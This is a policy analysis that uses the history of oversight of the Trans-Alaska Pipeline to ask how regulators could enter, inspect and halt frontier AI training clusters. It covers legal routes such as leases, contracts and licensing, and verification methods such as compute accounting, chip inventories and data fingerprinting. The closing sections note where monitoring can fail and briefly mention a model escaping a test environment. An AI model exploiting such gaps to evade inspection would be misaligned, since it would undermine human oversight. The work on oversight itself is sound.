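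But BLM has more recently made decisions based on what it assumed other agencies were doing. In 2018, it drew up an internal list of responsibilities to go with its move from engineering reviews to managing land and permits, and it assumed in the list that PHMSA had taken on a larger role. BLM sent the list to the other JPO agencies and received comments from four. When GAO later interviewed eight agencies, officials from six, including PHMSA, said they were unfamiliar with it. PHMSA may well have been doing the work anyway, since its own rules had become much stricter, but BLM's list was not good evidence of that.

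### The tank-cleaning fire of 2023

The fire at the terminal in August 2023 raised a different problem. Three JPO agencies afterwards sent the citizens' council a letter describing the responsibilities of five agencies.

No single agency had authority over every aspect of tank cleaning, but this need not be a problem, because several agencies together might cover them all. The more worrying point in the letter, according to GAO, was that the five agencies had no specific authority over the process, and perhaps no authority over it at all.

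The old problem with the tanks was that several agencies could have inspected them, and some left the work to others. Tank cleaning seems to be a different problem, a gap where no law assigns the work to anyone. Agencies can resolve an overlap by agreeing that one of them will act and the others will check that it does, but filling a gap takes a statute, a regulation or a new contract term.

If federal and state agencies both had the power to examine a training run on an AI cluster, a joint office could divide the work between them. If neither had that power, they would need a new law first.

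The gap at Valdez may be narrower than the letter suggests. The Labor Department is responsible for worker safety there, and the Department of Natural Resources has a general power to require improvements and halt unsafe operations. Either might be able to intervene if it knew a cleaning job was dangerous. But being able to intervene does not oblige either agency to review the cleaning method beforehand or send an inspector on the day.

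Maintenance at the terminal is harder to classify. Two people familiar with the site told GAO that the maintenance backlog had grown in recent years, and that it was unclear which JPO agency could oversee clearing it. Several agencies may have that authority without realising it, or none may. The agencies would have to compare their powers over each kind of maintenance to find out whether they need a better agreement or a new rule.

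## The right to enter and to order a stop: land agreements and their AI equivalents

Pipeline inspectors can go onto the line, demand its records and stop the oil mainly because the owners agreed to this in 1974 in exchange for crossing public land. Officials at Abilene have no such agreement. They would have to get similar powers by making them a condition of something else that AI companies want from government, or through a new statute.

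### What the owners agreed to

The federal right-of-way agreement, which the Department of the Interior renewed in 2003, gave the oil companies a strip of land 50 feet wide plus the ground under the pipe. The initial rent was only $105,000 a year, so the agreement's main value to the government was control. In the opening principles, the companies "consent and shall submit to such review, inspection and compliance procedures" as the agreement provides.

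Most of the powers belong to the Authorized Officer, an employee to whom the Secretary of the Interior delegates authority over the pipeline. According to the U.S. Geological Survey, the first was Andrew P. Rollins Jr., who headed a new Alaska Pipeline Office from 23 January 1974, the day the parties signed.

**Entry.** The United States has a "continuing and reasonable right of physical entry to any part of the Pipeline". So do its contractors and anyone else the Authorized Officer names in writing. Because a right of entry is of little use where there are no roads, the owners must also maintain access roads and airstrips for federal and state representatives. If the officer asks, they must provide officials with meals, living quarters and office space at government expense.

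**Data.** The officer may ask for any data on construction, operation or maintenance at any time. The owners must keep complete records, including records of leaks, and immediately report anything that threatens the pipeline's integrity. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) still uses this power. GAO reported in 2025 that BLM collects data on the drainage beneath the oil tanks at Valdez. BLM's *Pipeline Monitoring* web page describes the rest of the work as field inspections and emergency exercises, run from Anchorage, Valdez and Fairbanks.

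**Technical conditions** cover earthquakes, unstable slopes, river crossings, corrosion and surging glaciers. Some are very specific. One limits the oil in treated water leaving the Valdez terminal to 10 parts per million, averaged over a week. The officer may also order changes to the pipeline, at the owners' expense, to protect its integrity or remove a danger to the public.

The owners could not build any segment without a written Notice to Proceed. They first submitted a preliminary design, which the officer had 30 days to review. They then submitted a final design with supporting data, which he had 90 days to review. If he asked for more data, the 90 days restarted when he received it. The owners could treat a missed deadline as a refusal and appeal to the Secretary.

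The state still uses a similar power over new work. The Alaska Department of Natural Resources' *Analysis and Proposed Decision* records that Alyeska had to request a change to its state agreement to put a buried sill by the Sagavanirktok River and a storage area near the pipeline.

Two less obvious clauses matter more for AI. The first requires the owners, of which there were seven in 1974, to appoint a common agent with an office in Anchorage to receive government orders on behalf of all of them. That agent is Alyeska, so the pipeline has one responsible operator partly because the government required one. The second, which lawyers call a flow-down clause, binds every contractor and subcontractor to the agreement's detailed conditions and requires the owners to ensure that each contract includes them.

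### The state agreement and the renewals

Alaska granted its own agreement on 3 May 1974. Section 24 lets the state's Pipeline Coordinator order a temporary shutdown of any pipeline facility at any time to protect public health or the environment, according to a fact sheet in the Alaska Senate's *Joint Hearing* (1990).

The state had a stronger power to stop operations as a landlord than as an environmental regulator. The director of environmental quality at the state's environmental department told the same hearing that the department had "no express statutory authority to shut down the operations of any business". If Alyeska broke a permit condition, the department could seek an order requiring the company to comply, and Alyeska might then choose to shut down instead of fixing the problem.

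Both agreements originally ran for 30 years. State law limited renewals to 10 years until the legislature changed it. State senator Gene Therriault proposed a maximum of 30 years in his *Sponsor Statement* for the bill. Alaska renewed its agreement in November 2002 and the federal government followed in January 2003, each for 30 years from 2004.

A renewal gives a government another chance to demand improvements, because the owners need its signature. In April 2002 the two officials leading the JPO reported that every compliance issue was resolved, on an acceptable path to resolution or due for review, according to Petroleum News. The governments therefore renewed the agreements before Alyeska had fixed everything. With a 10-year limit, Alaska could have reviewed its agreement again in 2014. Even 10 years would be too long for an AI cluster, since its owner may replace the chips at least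 once in that time.

### How a stop order works

The Authorized Officer can suspend any activity on the pipeline, including the flow of oil, if the public or the environment needs immediate protection, or if the owners have failed to comply with a safety or environmental term or an order enforcing one.

1. The officer gives the order, by telephone if necessary, and confirms it in writing with reasons. He consults the owners first if there is time.
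2. Within six hours he sends the Secretary a copy and a preliminary report. The Secretary must review the order promptly but does not have to act on it.
3. The owners must comply promptly, even if they intend to appeal.
4. If they appeal, the Secretary has seven days from receiving the full papers to decide. If he misses the deadline, the owners may treat the appeal as denied, which makes it the department's final decision.
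5. The owners may also ask the officer at any time for permission to restart, and he has five days to answer. If he does not answer, the request fails, but he must authorise a restart promptly once the danger is over.

If there is a breach of the agreement but no emergency, he needs the Secretary's written approval before stopping the whole line. He does not need it for smaller suspensions. An order should cover only the affected area or activity, as far as practicable.

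The power to order a stop is well designed because one official can act within minutes, a superior learns of it the same day, and the operator gets a quick appeal while the oil stays shut off. Ending the right-of-way is a separate and much slower process. The owners normally get at least 60 days to correct a breach, unless the breach is an unpaid bill.

An official might not dare to order a shutdown, because it would have stopped both the oil and the royalties. Alaska reported $53.5 million in royalties from North Slope oil in July 1990 alone. The hearing was about the economic harm of a shutdown, after at least three threats of an unscheduled one since the Exxon Valdez spill. Having these powers also did not help expose the corrosion before 1989.

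### Does AI oversight need public land?

The case for thinking that a joint office for AI would be weaker than Alaska's has three premises:

1. The strongest powers over the pipeline come from consent that its owners gave in exchange for land.
2. Most AI clusters stand on private land, so their owners have given no such consent.
3. A joint office does not create new powers.

If all three are true, federal and state officials could form a joint office for Abilene and still have no right to examine a training run.

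The weak environmental powers of 1990 support the first premise, but federal pipeline safety law counts against it. That law lets PHMSA's inspectors enter an operator's premises at reasonable times after showing their credentials. If the agency finds a pipeline hazardous, it can order the operator to restrict or suspend its use. These powers apply on private land too, and they never required Alyeska's consent. Consent was therefore only one way to get the power to stop the oil. Its main advantage was letting Interior tailor the terms to this one pipeline.

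Land also matters less than the premise implies. The federal right of entry covers "any part of the Pipeline", including parts on state and private land. The government controlled only some of the route, but it could ask for access to the whole pipeline because the owners had no alternative to crossing the land it controlled. A company planning a data centre can usually find another site, but it may have great difficulty finding another gigawatt of electricity or another supplier of advanced chips.

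The second premise is true of Abilene and, it seems, of nearly all the largest clusters, though it could hold for fewer of them if companies accept the federal government's offers of land. The third is correct, as the JPO's own agreements show. The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that an AI office would need another source of power, which need not be land.

### Leases of federal sites

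President Biden's executive order of January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, came closest to copying the pipeline bargain. It required the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three federal sites that companies could lease for AI data centres. In return, companies would meet security requirements and help the government evaluate the national security risks of models developed there. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to carry out the evaluations.

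President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The new order also offers federal land, but its purpose is to speed up data centre construction, and it does not require model evaluations. The Energy Department chose four sites that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

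A department could still put inspection terms in an individual lease. An ordinary landlord's right of entry would let an official see the building, its wiring and its fuel tanks. To learn about a training run, the official would need a clause, like the pipeline's data clause, that covers what the chips compute.

The tenant might well be a data centre company with no access to that information. The flow-down clause would help here. If a site like Abilene stood on federal land, the lease could require Crusoe to put the inspection terms in its contract with Oracle, and Oracle to put them in its contract with OpenAI. It could also require the companies to name one agent to receive orders.

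Federal law requires a lease of military land to let the Defense Department revoke it at any time, unless the department decides that omitting this power would serve national defence or the public interest. But revoking a lease would be a drastic response to a safety fault that a developer could fix in a week, and a bank might refuse to lend billions of dollars against a lease that could end at any moment. A temporary suspension with a quick appeal, as on the pipeline, would be easier to use and would make the project easier to finance.

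### Permits, power and tax breaks

Data centres on private land still need things from government. Most of these come with some right to inspect, but for a narrow purpose.

The Clean Air Act lets EPA enter premises with an emissions source, check the monitoring equipment and copy the required records. At Abilene, an inspector could examine the gas turbines and their fuel logs. The logs might show roughly when the turbines were running at high output, but not whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions. Water permits are similarly limited, since they cover what the site discharges.

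A grid connection is more revealing because the utility measures the site's demand continuously. Large training runs can make demand swing as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. An analyst might recognise this pattern, but would not learn which model was being trained or whether it was dangerous. Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in 2025, requires many large users that connect after that year to have equipment for cutting their demand in a grid emergency. So Texas can already make some data centres cut their power use, but only to protect the electricity supply.

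State and local tax incentives can also include a right to enter. Under Texas law, a city's property tax abatement agreement must let city employees inspect the property to check that the owner has made the promised improvements. These inspectors can confirm that a building exists and perhaps that it contains the expected equipment. A legislature could ask for more, such as records of large training runs, but a company that disliked the terms could forgo the tax break or build in another state.

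Officials could not simply add AI inspection to all these permits. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms took the farmers' property without compensation. The Court said that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally remain lawful. A government can make access a condition of a permit if the condition has an "essential nexus" with the permit's purpose and is roughly proportionate to the effects of the permitted activity. An air permit can therefore require access to check a turbine's fuel use, but probably not to read OpenAI's training records.

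### Chips and government contracts

Chips are the closest AI equivalent to the pipeline's route, because a company cannot train a leading model without them and few suppliers make them. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and its officials can check how foreign buyers use them. Those export conditions do not apply to domestic sales, such as when Nvidia sells chips to Oracle for use in Texas.

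Congress could also attach conditions to domestic sales. The most natural ones would cover how many chips a buyer has, where they are and who receives them in any resale. A 2025 bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Such information would help inspectors find clusters, but they would need further powers to learn what the chips were doing.

Government contracts have the advantage of binding the developer directly. When a federal agency buys an AI service, its contract can let auditors examine certain records and let security assessors test the systems that hold government data. These checks usually concern the service being bought, but the agency could also ask to see the safety tests from the training run that produced the model, or to test the model itself before release.

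The developer would be consenting, much as the pipeline's owners did. But unlike the owners, who needed the land to build, it could turn down the contract and continue training. A contract for an existing model might also not cover the next one.

### A licence, and the law on warrants

Congress could instead forbid companies to train models above a certain scale without a licence, and require licensees to accept inspection. The requirement would apply wherever a developer trained its models and whatever chips it used. In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would go part of the way, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to join an Energy Department evaluation programme and hand over information on request, possibly including code, training data and weights. They could not release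 a model without complying.

A power to demand information is easier to create than a power to enter premises. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes, so officials normally need a warrant or consent to enter. The pipeline agreement included that consent in advance, but a statute imposed on an unwilling company does not provide it.

In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. He had received no complaint about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let him into the working area without a warrant, although the safety law did not require one. The Supreme Court sided with the owner in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), but it also made the warrant easy to get. An inspector need not suspect a violation and can instead show that the business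 was chosen under a neutral inspection plan.

The Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that turned up stolen vehicles, and it set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also protect the owner about as well as a warrant would, by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

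AI companies would have a good argument that this exception does not cover them. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard. It held that hotels did not qualify despite their many regulations, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

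A government lawyer could reply that training a frontier model does pose such a risk. The reply has some force, but the industry has no long history of close regulation, and Congress would be unwise to make an inspection programme depend on winning that argument.

*Patel* also offers a safer way to get records. The hotels' main complaint was that a manager who refused to hand over the guest registers could be arrested on the spot. The Court explained that the city could still have required the registers if hotels first had a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The same would presumably apply to records of training runs.

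A statute for regular entry to data centres would therefore need at least these terms:

- **A defined set of sites.** It should cover clusters above a stated computing capacity, including those that a developer rents. A landlord generally cannot consent to a search of a tenant's premises, as the Supreme Court held in *Chapman v. United States* (1961), so Lancium's permission would not be enough to search Oracle's machine rooms.
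- **A limited subject.** Inspectors might examine chip inventories, logs of large training runs and the controls on the weights, but not a customer's unrelated data.
- **A neutral schedule.** Federal law requires at least four inspections a year of every underground mine, for example, so an inspector cannot single out one owner for frequent visits.
- **A judge in case of refusal.** If a company refused entry, inspectors would apply for a warrant. For records, the company would have a chance to object before it faced a penalty.
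- **Named inspectors.** The statute should state whether state officials may take part and how they must protect trade secrets.

The mining law is a good model for an AI statute. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the law's warrantless inspections, partly because the law set their frequency and standards. The Court noted that if a mine owner refused entry, the government had to go to court instead of forcing its way in. An AI statute could use the same design and add a warrant procedure in case judges decided that AI was not a closely regulated industry.

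### The building or the training run

Officials can learn about the building and its use of resources from air and water permits, grid connections and tax incentives. Conditions on chip sales could also give them an inventory of the equipment inside. None of these sources, in its usual form, lets an inspector find out what a model is learning or whether the developer has followed its own safety plan.

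A federal lease could give inspectors access to the training run if its terms bound the developer as well as the tenant. A government contract could do the same for as long as the developer wanted the government's business. Only a statute would cover a developer that needed neither a lease nor a contract, and it would also be the firmest basis for a power to suspend a run. Congress would have to create that power expressly, because a right to inspect does not include a right to order a stop.

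## Technical expertise: what pipeline regulators missed and how they caught up

The right to enter a site and demand its records is of little use to inspectors who cannot judge what they find. The Interior Department had both rights over the pipeline from 1974, but in the late 1980s neither its Bureau of Land Management (BLM) nor the other agencies had the engineers to check what Alyeska told them. The joint office brought in more staff, but many of the pipeline's faults became known only after a congressional hearing in 1993 and the outside audits that followed.

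### Reviewing and independent checking

Independent checking means testing an operator's claims with the regulator's own data or analysis, while reviewing means reading the operator's reports to see whether they are complete and meet the rules. A review is cheaper, but it will usually miss an error in the measurements behind a report.

Before 1988, Alyeska interpreted the data from its smart pigs in a way that revealed corrosion only where the pipe wall had lost half its thickness. A clean survey therefore meant only that no spot had lost that much. An official who just reviewed the survey would have seen a good result, but one who checked it independently might have asked how small a defect the pig could find, analysed the raw measurements, or picked some places to dig up the pipe.

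The pigs Alyeska introduced in 1988 and 1989 could detect losses as small as 30 per cent and 10 per cent respectively, which helps explain why the number of suspect places rose so sharply.

Regulators can sometimes check a company's work independently without separate instruments. The Transportation Department based its 1990 decision about pipeline pressure on its own analysis of Alyeska's measurements.

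### Five agencies and their own requirements

GAO's 1991 audit focused on 1985 to 1989. The auditors listed the requirements that each of the five main agencies was supposed to enforce, then asked the agencies whether Alyeska was meeting them. For the most part, the agencies could not say.

BLM and Alaska's Department of Natural Resources, which had the broadest powers, did worst. They had no checklists for inspections, no criteria for deciding whether Alyeska complied and no procedure for following up problems. The other three agencies kept better records, but all five were short of people:

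- BLM had two field inspectors. They visited the pipeline almost every week, but spent so much time on repair projects that they had little left for checking other requirements.
- The Department of Natural Resources had one part-time inspector and relied on BLM's.
- The Transportation Department's western pipeline safety office had two inspectors for up to 14 states until mid-1988, when it gained a third. (The department put the number of states at 12.) It made two partial inspections of the pipeline in five years.
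- EPA had one person working on the pipeline part-time.
- Alaska's Department of Environmental Conservation had staff in Valdez, but they worked mainly on air and water permits.

The federal government once had far more expertise. While Alyeska was building the pipeline, Interior's Alaska Pipeline Office employed about 150 engineers and scientists and also hired consultants.

Officials at BLM and the state department told GAO that by the late 1980s they had neither the time nor the expertise to examine Alyeska's performance data thoroughly. Neither agency hired outside engineers between 1985 and 1989. BLM could have done so at no cost to the government, because the right-of-way agreement obliged Alyeska to repay BLM's reasonable oversight costs. The deputy director of BLM's Alaska office said the agency did not view itself as a regulator, which may explain why it did not hire them.

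The agencies did not need engineering expertise to spot some of the problems, but they had not reviewed the Alyeska reports that described them. Alyeska's records showed that 16 of the 69 meters for monitoring groundwater in the slopes at the Valdez terminal were broken. Its written critiques of oil spill drills described the same radio failures year after year. BLM's inspectors attended about half the drills but did not read the critiques, because they feared that doing so would make Alyeska's field staff less candid with their managers.

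### The leak detector

Alyeska used two computerised systems, along with air and ground patrols, to detect leaks. One system monitored for the drop in flow or pressure that a large rupture would cause between pump stations. The other, designed for slower leaks, ran every 30 minutes. It compared the oil entering the pipeline with the oil leaving at Valdez, adjusted for temperature and pressure, and sounded an alarm if the difference was too large.

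Interior and the state had approved an alarm threshold of 750 barrels a day for the pipeline's leak-detection system. After the system missed the 15,000-barrel sabotage spill in 1978, Interior told Alyeska to make the system work as designed or request a temporary waiver. Alyeska replied that the threshold came from smaller pipelines and caused too many false alarms, and proposed one that varied with operating conditions. Interior agreed.

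The typical leak-detection threshold became 3,000 barrels a day, and GAO found that it sometimes exceeded 12,000. Low cloud could stop patrol flights over the mountain passes for a few days at a time. A leak just below the typical threshold would lose almost 9,000 barrels in three days.

The pipeline had 14 spills between 1977 and the audit. Six were above the 750-barrel threshold in force at the time, but none set off the alarm, and people discovered every one by sight.

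Alyeska objected that it had overhauled the system since 1979. The only sizeable spill from the main pipe after that was in 1981, and someone noticed it before the computer had time to detect it. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the newer system had never caught a real spill. Only a test could show whether it worked, and no agency had ever required one. The joint office scheduled the first test for July 1991.

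### Alyeska's safety record

Alyeska worried that the public would read GAO's audit as a criticism of the pipeline itself. Its president, James Hermiller, wrote in an August 1991 letter to the Los Angeles Times, *Alaska Pipeline Has Excellent Safety Record*, that corrosion had never caused a leak from the main pipe. He added that in more than ten years no leak from it had exceeded 50 barrels and the system had been out of service only 0.4 per cent of the time.

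This was a good record, and GAO did not dispute it, since its audit was of the regulators. But a pipe that has never leaked can still be close to leaking. When Hermiller wrote, Alyeska was replacing 8.5 miles of corroded pipe that had never leaked.

The Transportation Department similarly defended its own work. It told GAO that it had no reason to inspect more often before the corrosion was discovered, partly because a 1984 study commissioned by Alyeska had examined the pipe in 33 places and found it in excellent condition. The department made a stronger point when it said that the pig surveys, which it had recommended during construction, had found the corrosion before any oil escaped.

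Hermiller also complained that GAO had largely ignored the improvements made since 1990. The published audit does describe them, up to April 1991.

### The first year of the joint office

BLM's pipeline staff grew from 7 positions in 1989 to 18 in 1991, including two corrosion engineers. The state also had 18 people in the JPO, and the Transportation Department and the Fish and Wildlife Service had one each, for a total of 38. The office hired a consultant to help review Alyeska's corrosion programme.

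Inspectors from different agencies went out together and learned each other's techniques. Officials compared Alyeska's leak detector with those on other pipelines. In 1990 a former employee of an Alyeska contractor alleged that crews had not properly done the ultrasonic tests used to confirm the pigs' findings. The Transportation Department and BLM investigated and concluded that supervision had been lax but the tests were sound.

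Much of this new effort went into corrosion and oil spills, the two problems that had embarrassed the agencies in 1989, but most of the next set of faults were in other areas.

### The audits of 1993

Whistleblowers and congressional staff raised new safety concerns, and a House subcommittee held hearings in July 1993. The next month, BLM hired a consulting firm, Quality Technology Company, as its auditor. The firm's team spent six weeks on site, including visits to the Valdez terminal and three pump stations.

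In November, Quality Technology reported 22 broad categories of deficiency. It considered six of them, including widespread violations of the electrical code, capable of causing deaths or an oil spill. It also called Alyeska's quality programme, the company's system for checking its own work, "dysfunctional". Alyeska's inspectors reported to the vice-president for engineering and projects, so they lacked the independence to record problems freely.

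A regulator that relies on a company's reports also relies on employees' willingness to report problems. According to GAO's 1995 assessment, most of the Alyeska employees who responded to a spring 1994 survey felt encouraged to pass on bad news, but a quarter thought it would be unwelcome and would likely lead to retribution or inaction.

The pipeline's owners ordered their own assessment from another consulting firm, Arthur D. Little. Its teams, which included experts from five of the owners, spent nine months going through the system one facility at a time. They found more than 4,200 deficiencies, most of them much narrower than the ones Quality Technology had found. At one pump station, for example, people in some parts of the site could not see or hear the fire alarm.

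Alyeska then combined everything into one list of 4,920 tasks. It broke Quality Technology's 22 categories into 208 tasks and added 4,232 from Arthur D. Little. The remaining 480 or so came from other audits and studies, most of them done for Alyeska or its regulators. Because the owners' auditors supplied 86 per cent of the list, the total is a poor measure of what the regulators had discovered or missed.

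GAO reported how the tasks divided by priority and how many Alyeska had closed by the end of April 1995:

| Priority | What it covers | Tasks | From BLM's audit | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systems that prevent or limit a serious accident | 95 | 43 | 32 |
| 2 | Other systems needed for safety rules and reliable transport | 2,132 | 82 | 1,023 |
| 3 | Systems with minimal effect on safety | 2,105 | 62 | 1,469 |
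| 4 | Everything else, such as living quarters | 588 | 21 | 506 |
| Total | | 4,920 | 208 | 3,030 |

Under 2 per cent of the tasks had top priority, which may make the list look less serious than it was, because the second priority level included fire detection and suppression. BLM's audit, which took outside specialists six weeks, produced only 4 per cent of all the tasks but 45 per cent of the most important ones.

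Alyeska had hoped to finish by December 1994. By the end of April 1995 it had closed 62 per cent of the list, including 86 per cent of the least important tasks but only a third of the top-priority ones. It had started on everything at once instead of setting priorities, and many of the important tasks were also harder. In May 1994, at the JPO's request, Alyeska had drawn up a shorter list of the most important and expensive tasks. It spent about $222 million on corrections that year.

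### The 49,000 electrical defects

The electrical defects are a separate count, and adding them to the 4,920 would be a mistake. Only 47 tasks on the main list concerned the electrical systems, but to close them Alyeska had to inspect the whole pipeline and correct whatever it found.

Alyeska had already begun an electrical inspection, but Quality Technology judged it inadequate. Alyeska revised it, using criteria that the JPO approved, and finished in December 1994. Its inspectors found about 32,000 items that did not meet the criteria. Roughly 1,300 of these (4 per cent) were critical to workers' safety or the pipeline and had no backup. Electricians dealt with a further 17,000 minor faults, such as missing screws in cover plates.

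By the end of April 1995, Alyeska reported that it had corrected 26,122 of the more serious faults, or 82 per cent, and all the minor ones. GAO examined some of the corrections on site but did not verify the whole list. GAO's electrical engineer reviewed three of the 20 engineering studies that Alyeska had started and thought that the planned repairs should solve the problems.

### How the office reorganised

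In early 1994 the JPO hired the consulting firm Booz-Allen & Hamilton to assess its monitoring. The firm concluded that the JPO was not doing enough to prevent hazards. It named nine areas the JPO should watch, and JPO officials told GAO they had been concentrating on three: environmental protection, project design and project performance. According to Booz-Allen, close monitoring of Alyeska's maintenance, quality programme and drawing accuracy could have prevented most of the problems Quality Technology found.

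The JPO grew from 57 positions in 1993 to 84 in April 1995 and set up separate groups for surveillance, engineering, quality assurance and the right-of-way. The engineering group had only six positions. For the work on the list of deficiencies, the office used about 45 people from the engineering firm Stone & Webster, who reviewed Alyeska's repair plans and checked repairs on site. A second firm monitored the electrical repairs. Alyeska paid for the consultants.

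When Alyeska declared tasks finished, the JPO reviewed the paperwork for all of the top-priority ones and at least a fifth of the second-priority ones. GAO was encouraged by the changes but thought it too early to say whether they would succeed.

### The 2001 survey

By March 2000 the JPO had closed all but four of the 4,920 tasks, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Survey Report on Oversight Activities of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline System* (2001). One of the four combined 14 earlier tasks, mostly about drawings that did not match the installed equipment. The other three concerned remote control of valves, staff training, and bridges along the route.

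The auditors examined the files for 28 closed tasks, all from the top two levels, and found enough documentation in each. This is fairly weak evidence about the other closures, because the sample was small and the auditors chose cases related to recent allegations. It is even weaker evidence about the repairs themselves, because the JPO had followed up only 7 of the 28 with what it called surveillance, which could be "active" (a site visit) or "passive" (a review of data from Alyeska).

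The Interior Department Office of Inspector General did not try to judge whether the JPO's inspections were effective, because the JPO had no central record of them until November 1999 and was still entering old ones. It did find one instance of the old weakness, from April 1998, when the JPO reported that Alyeska complied with the fire safety terms at Valdez although nobody had reviewed whether the fire suppression system worked. The next year JPO staff found sludge that might have disabled part of the system, and they ordered a test.

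JPO staff also had no direct access to Alyeska's maintenance database, which listed 3,345 unfinished work orders in November 1999. They could ask the company for the data, but the auditors recommended giving them "read only" access so they could decide for themselves what to inspect. BLM agreed to arrange better access, complete the JPO's own database and check its reports more carefully.

### Shared staff or hired specialists?

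The main evidence for pooling expertise comes from corrosion oversight. Within about a year, agencies that had accepted Alyeska's corrosion figures were analysing them, and a federal safety inspector worked in the same office as BLM's corrosion engineers. But BLM and the state were also hiring during this time, so it is difficult to tell how much of the improvement came from sharing an office and how much from having more staff.

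The events of 1993 suggest that hired specialists and pressure from Congress mattered more than the joint office. The JPO had grown by half since 1991, yet in just six weeks Quality Technology identified serious weaknesses that the office had failed to get corrected. BLM could have commissioned such an audit at any time under its own agreement, with or without a joint office, but did not do so until one month after the hearings.

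Caution is needed because an audit as thorough as Arthur D. Little's might find thousands of faults in any large installation after 16 years of use, and because there is no similar pipeline without a joint office for comparison. Pooling probably also made the specialists more useful, because the JPO gave them one place to review Alyeska's plans for several agencies.

JPO officials told GAO in 1995 that periodic reviews by an independent body were critical if they and Alyeska were to keep improving. A joint office for AI clusters could let state inspectors draw on the model testers at the Commerce Department's CAISI, but it would have to hire or contract for any skill that none of its members had.

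## What inspectors could check at an AI training cluster

Inspectors of frontier AI could examine the site, the computation run there, the resulting model, and the developer's practices. Most site checks use existing methods, and specialists can test a model for many dangerous skills. Checking the computation is harder, and some of the methods for it are still being researched. The developer's practices probably matter most, but the evidence about them is in company records and employees' memories, so inspectors can gather it without access to the chips.

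### The site

The chips are the easiest part to check. An inspector at Abilene could compare Oracle's inventory with Nvidia's shipping records and count the chips in a random sample of racks. The electricity meter provides an independent check. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment there draws about 0.8 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing power, so an inventory that left out half the chips would not match the meter.

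*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance with a treaty, lists further methods. Security cameras, which are already standard in data centres, could show whether anyone removes chips or tampers with monitoring equipment. Suppliers of other specialised parts could reveal an undeclared data centre. Inspectors could also compare a building with its declared design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants, to make sure that no hidden room holds a second cluster.

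A government that expects a rival to cheat might want all of this. An ordinary inventory would probably be enough for a joint office in the United States, because a company hiding a cluster would also have to hide it from its lenders and its utility.

Network security takes more skill to judge. A thief might copy the weights out of the cluster, or a model might get out of a closed test environment. Specialists look for weaknesses that would allow either by trying to break through the barriers under agreed rules. Getting through proves that a weakness exists, but failing to get through doesn't rule one out, because the specialists have limited time. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has done such testing for operators of critical infrastructure who asked for it.

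### The computation

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100. Suppose also that only 40 per cent of this capacity is used, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.

- The cluster does 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second.
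- A run of 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
- Three years, the longest gap between PHMSA's inspections of the pipeline, is 1,095 days, enough for about 38 such runs back to back.

If all of Abilene could work as one machine, it would finish a training run of that size in under three days. A pipeline changes little in three years, but an AI inspector who returned after that long would find that dozens of runs had started and ended. The office would therefore need records that build up between visits and some way to check them.

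*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. If the verified entries leave too few chip-hours for a forbidden run, no such run can have taken place. (A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and the 29-day run takes about 69 million of them.)

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes in detail a register of a company's computing jobs. The company would log the chip-hours, chip type, time and user for every job. For research jobs, it would also log the code and datasets. Software and staff would sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, checking for misuse, and research that makes models more capable. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In one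 invented example, capability research uses 64 per cent of the computing and serving customers uses 19 per cent.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version would withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with extra measures. The cluster of 100,000 chips can do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If the same error applied to a single cluster, the accounts could omit 7.6 × 10^25 operations, enough for a fairly large training run.

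The auditor also has to check that the entries are true, for example by repeating part of a job. The auditor could start from one saved copy of the weights, carry out the declared steps on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. This would require a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code, and small numerical differences between machines complicate the comparison.

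Swings in power demand can reveal a training run, but they are becoming a less reliable sign because developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Dean and Larsen count those attempts as a form of internal use, and their power demand may look much like that of serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the further difficulty that developers are getting better at spreading one run over many smaller clusters.

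Other methods need new equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests connecting chips in groups of, say, 128 that exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with anything outside it. Such a group could still run a model that answers questions, but it could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Other researchers want hardware on or near the chip to compare the chip's memory with the declared job.

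*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers fingerprinting the data that goes in and out of a cluster. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. If a verifier holds the codes, the company cannot later swap in different data undetected, because the codes would no longer match. The paper does not address whether a declared job complies with the rules, so even a perfect system of this kind would only give inspectors an accurate description of a run, and somebody would still have to judge whether the run complied.

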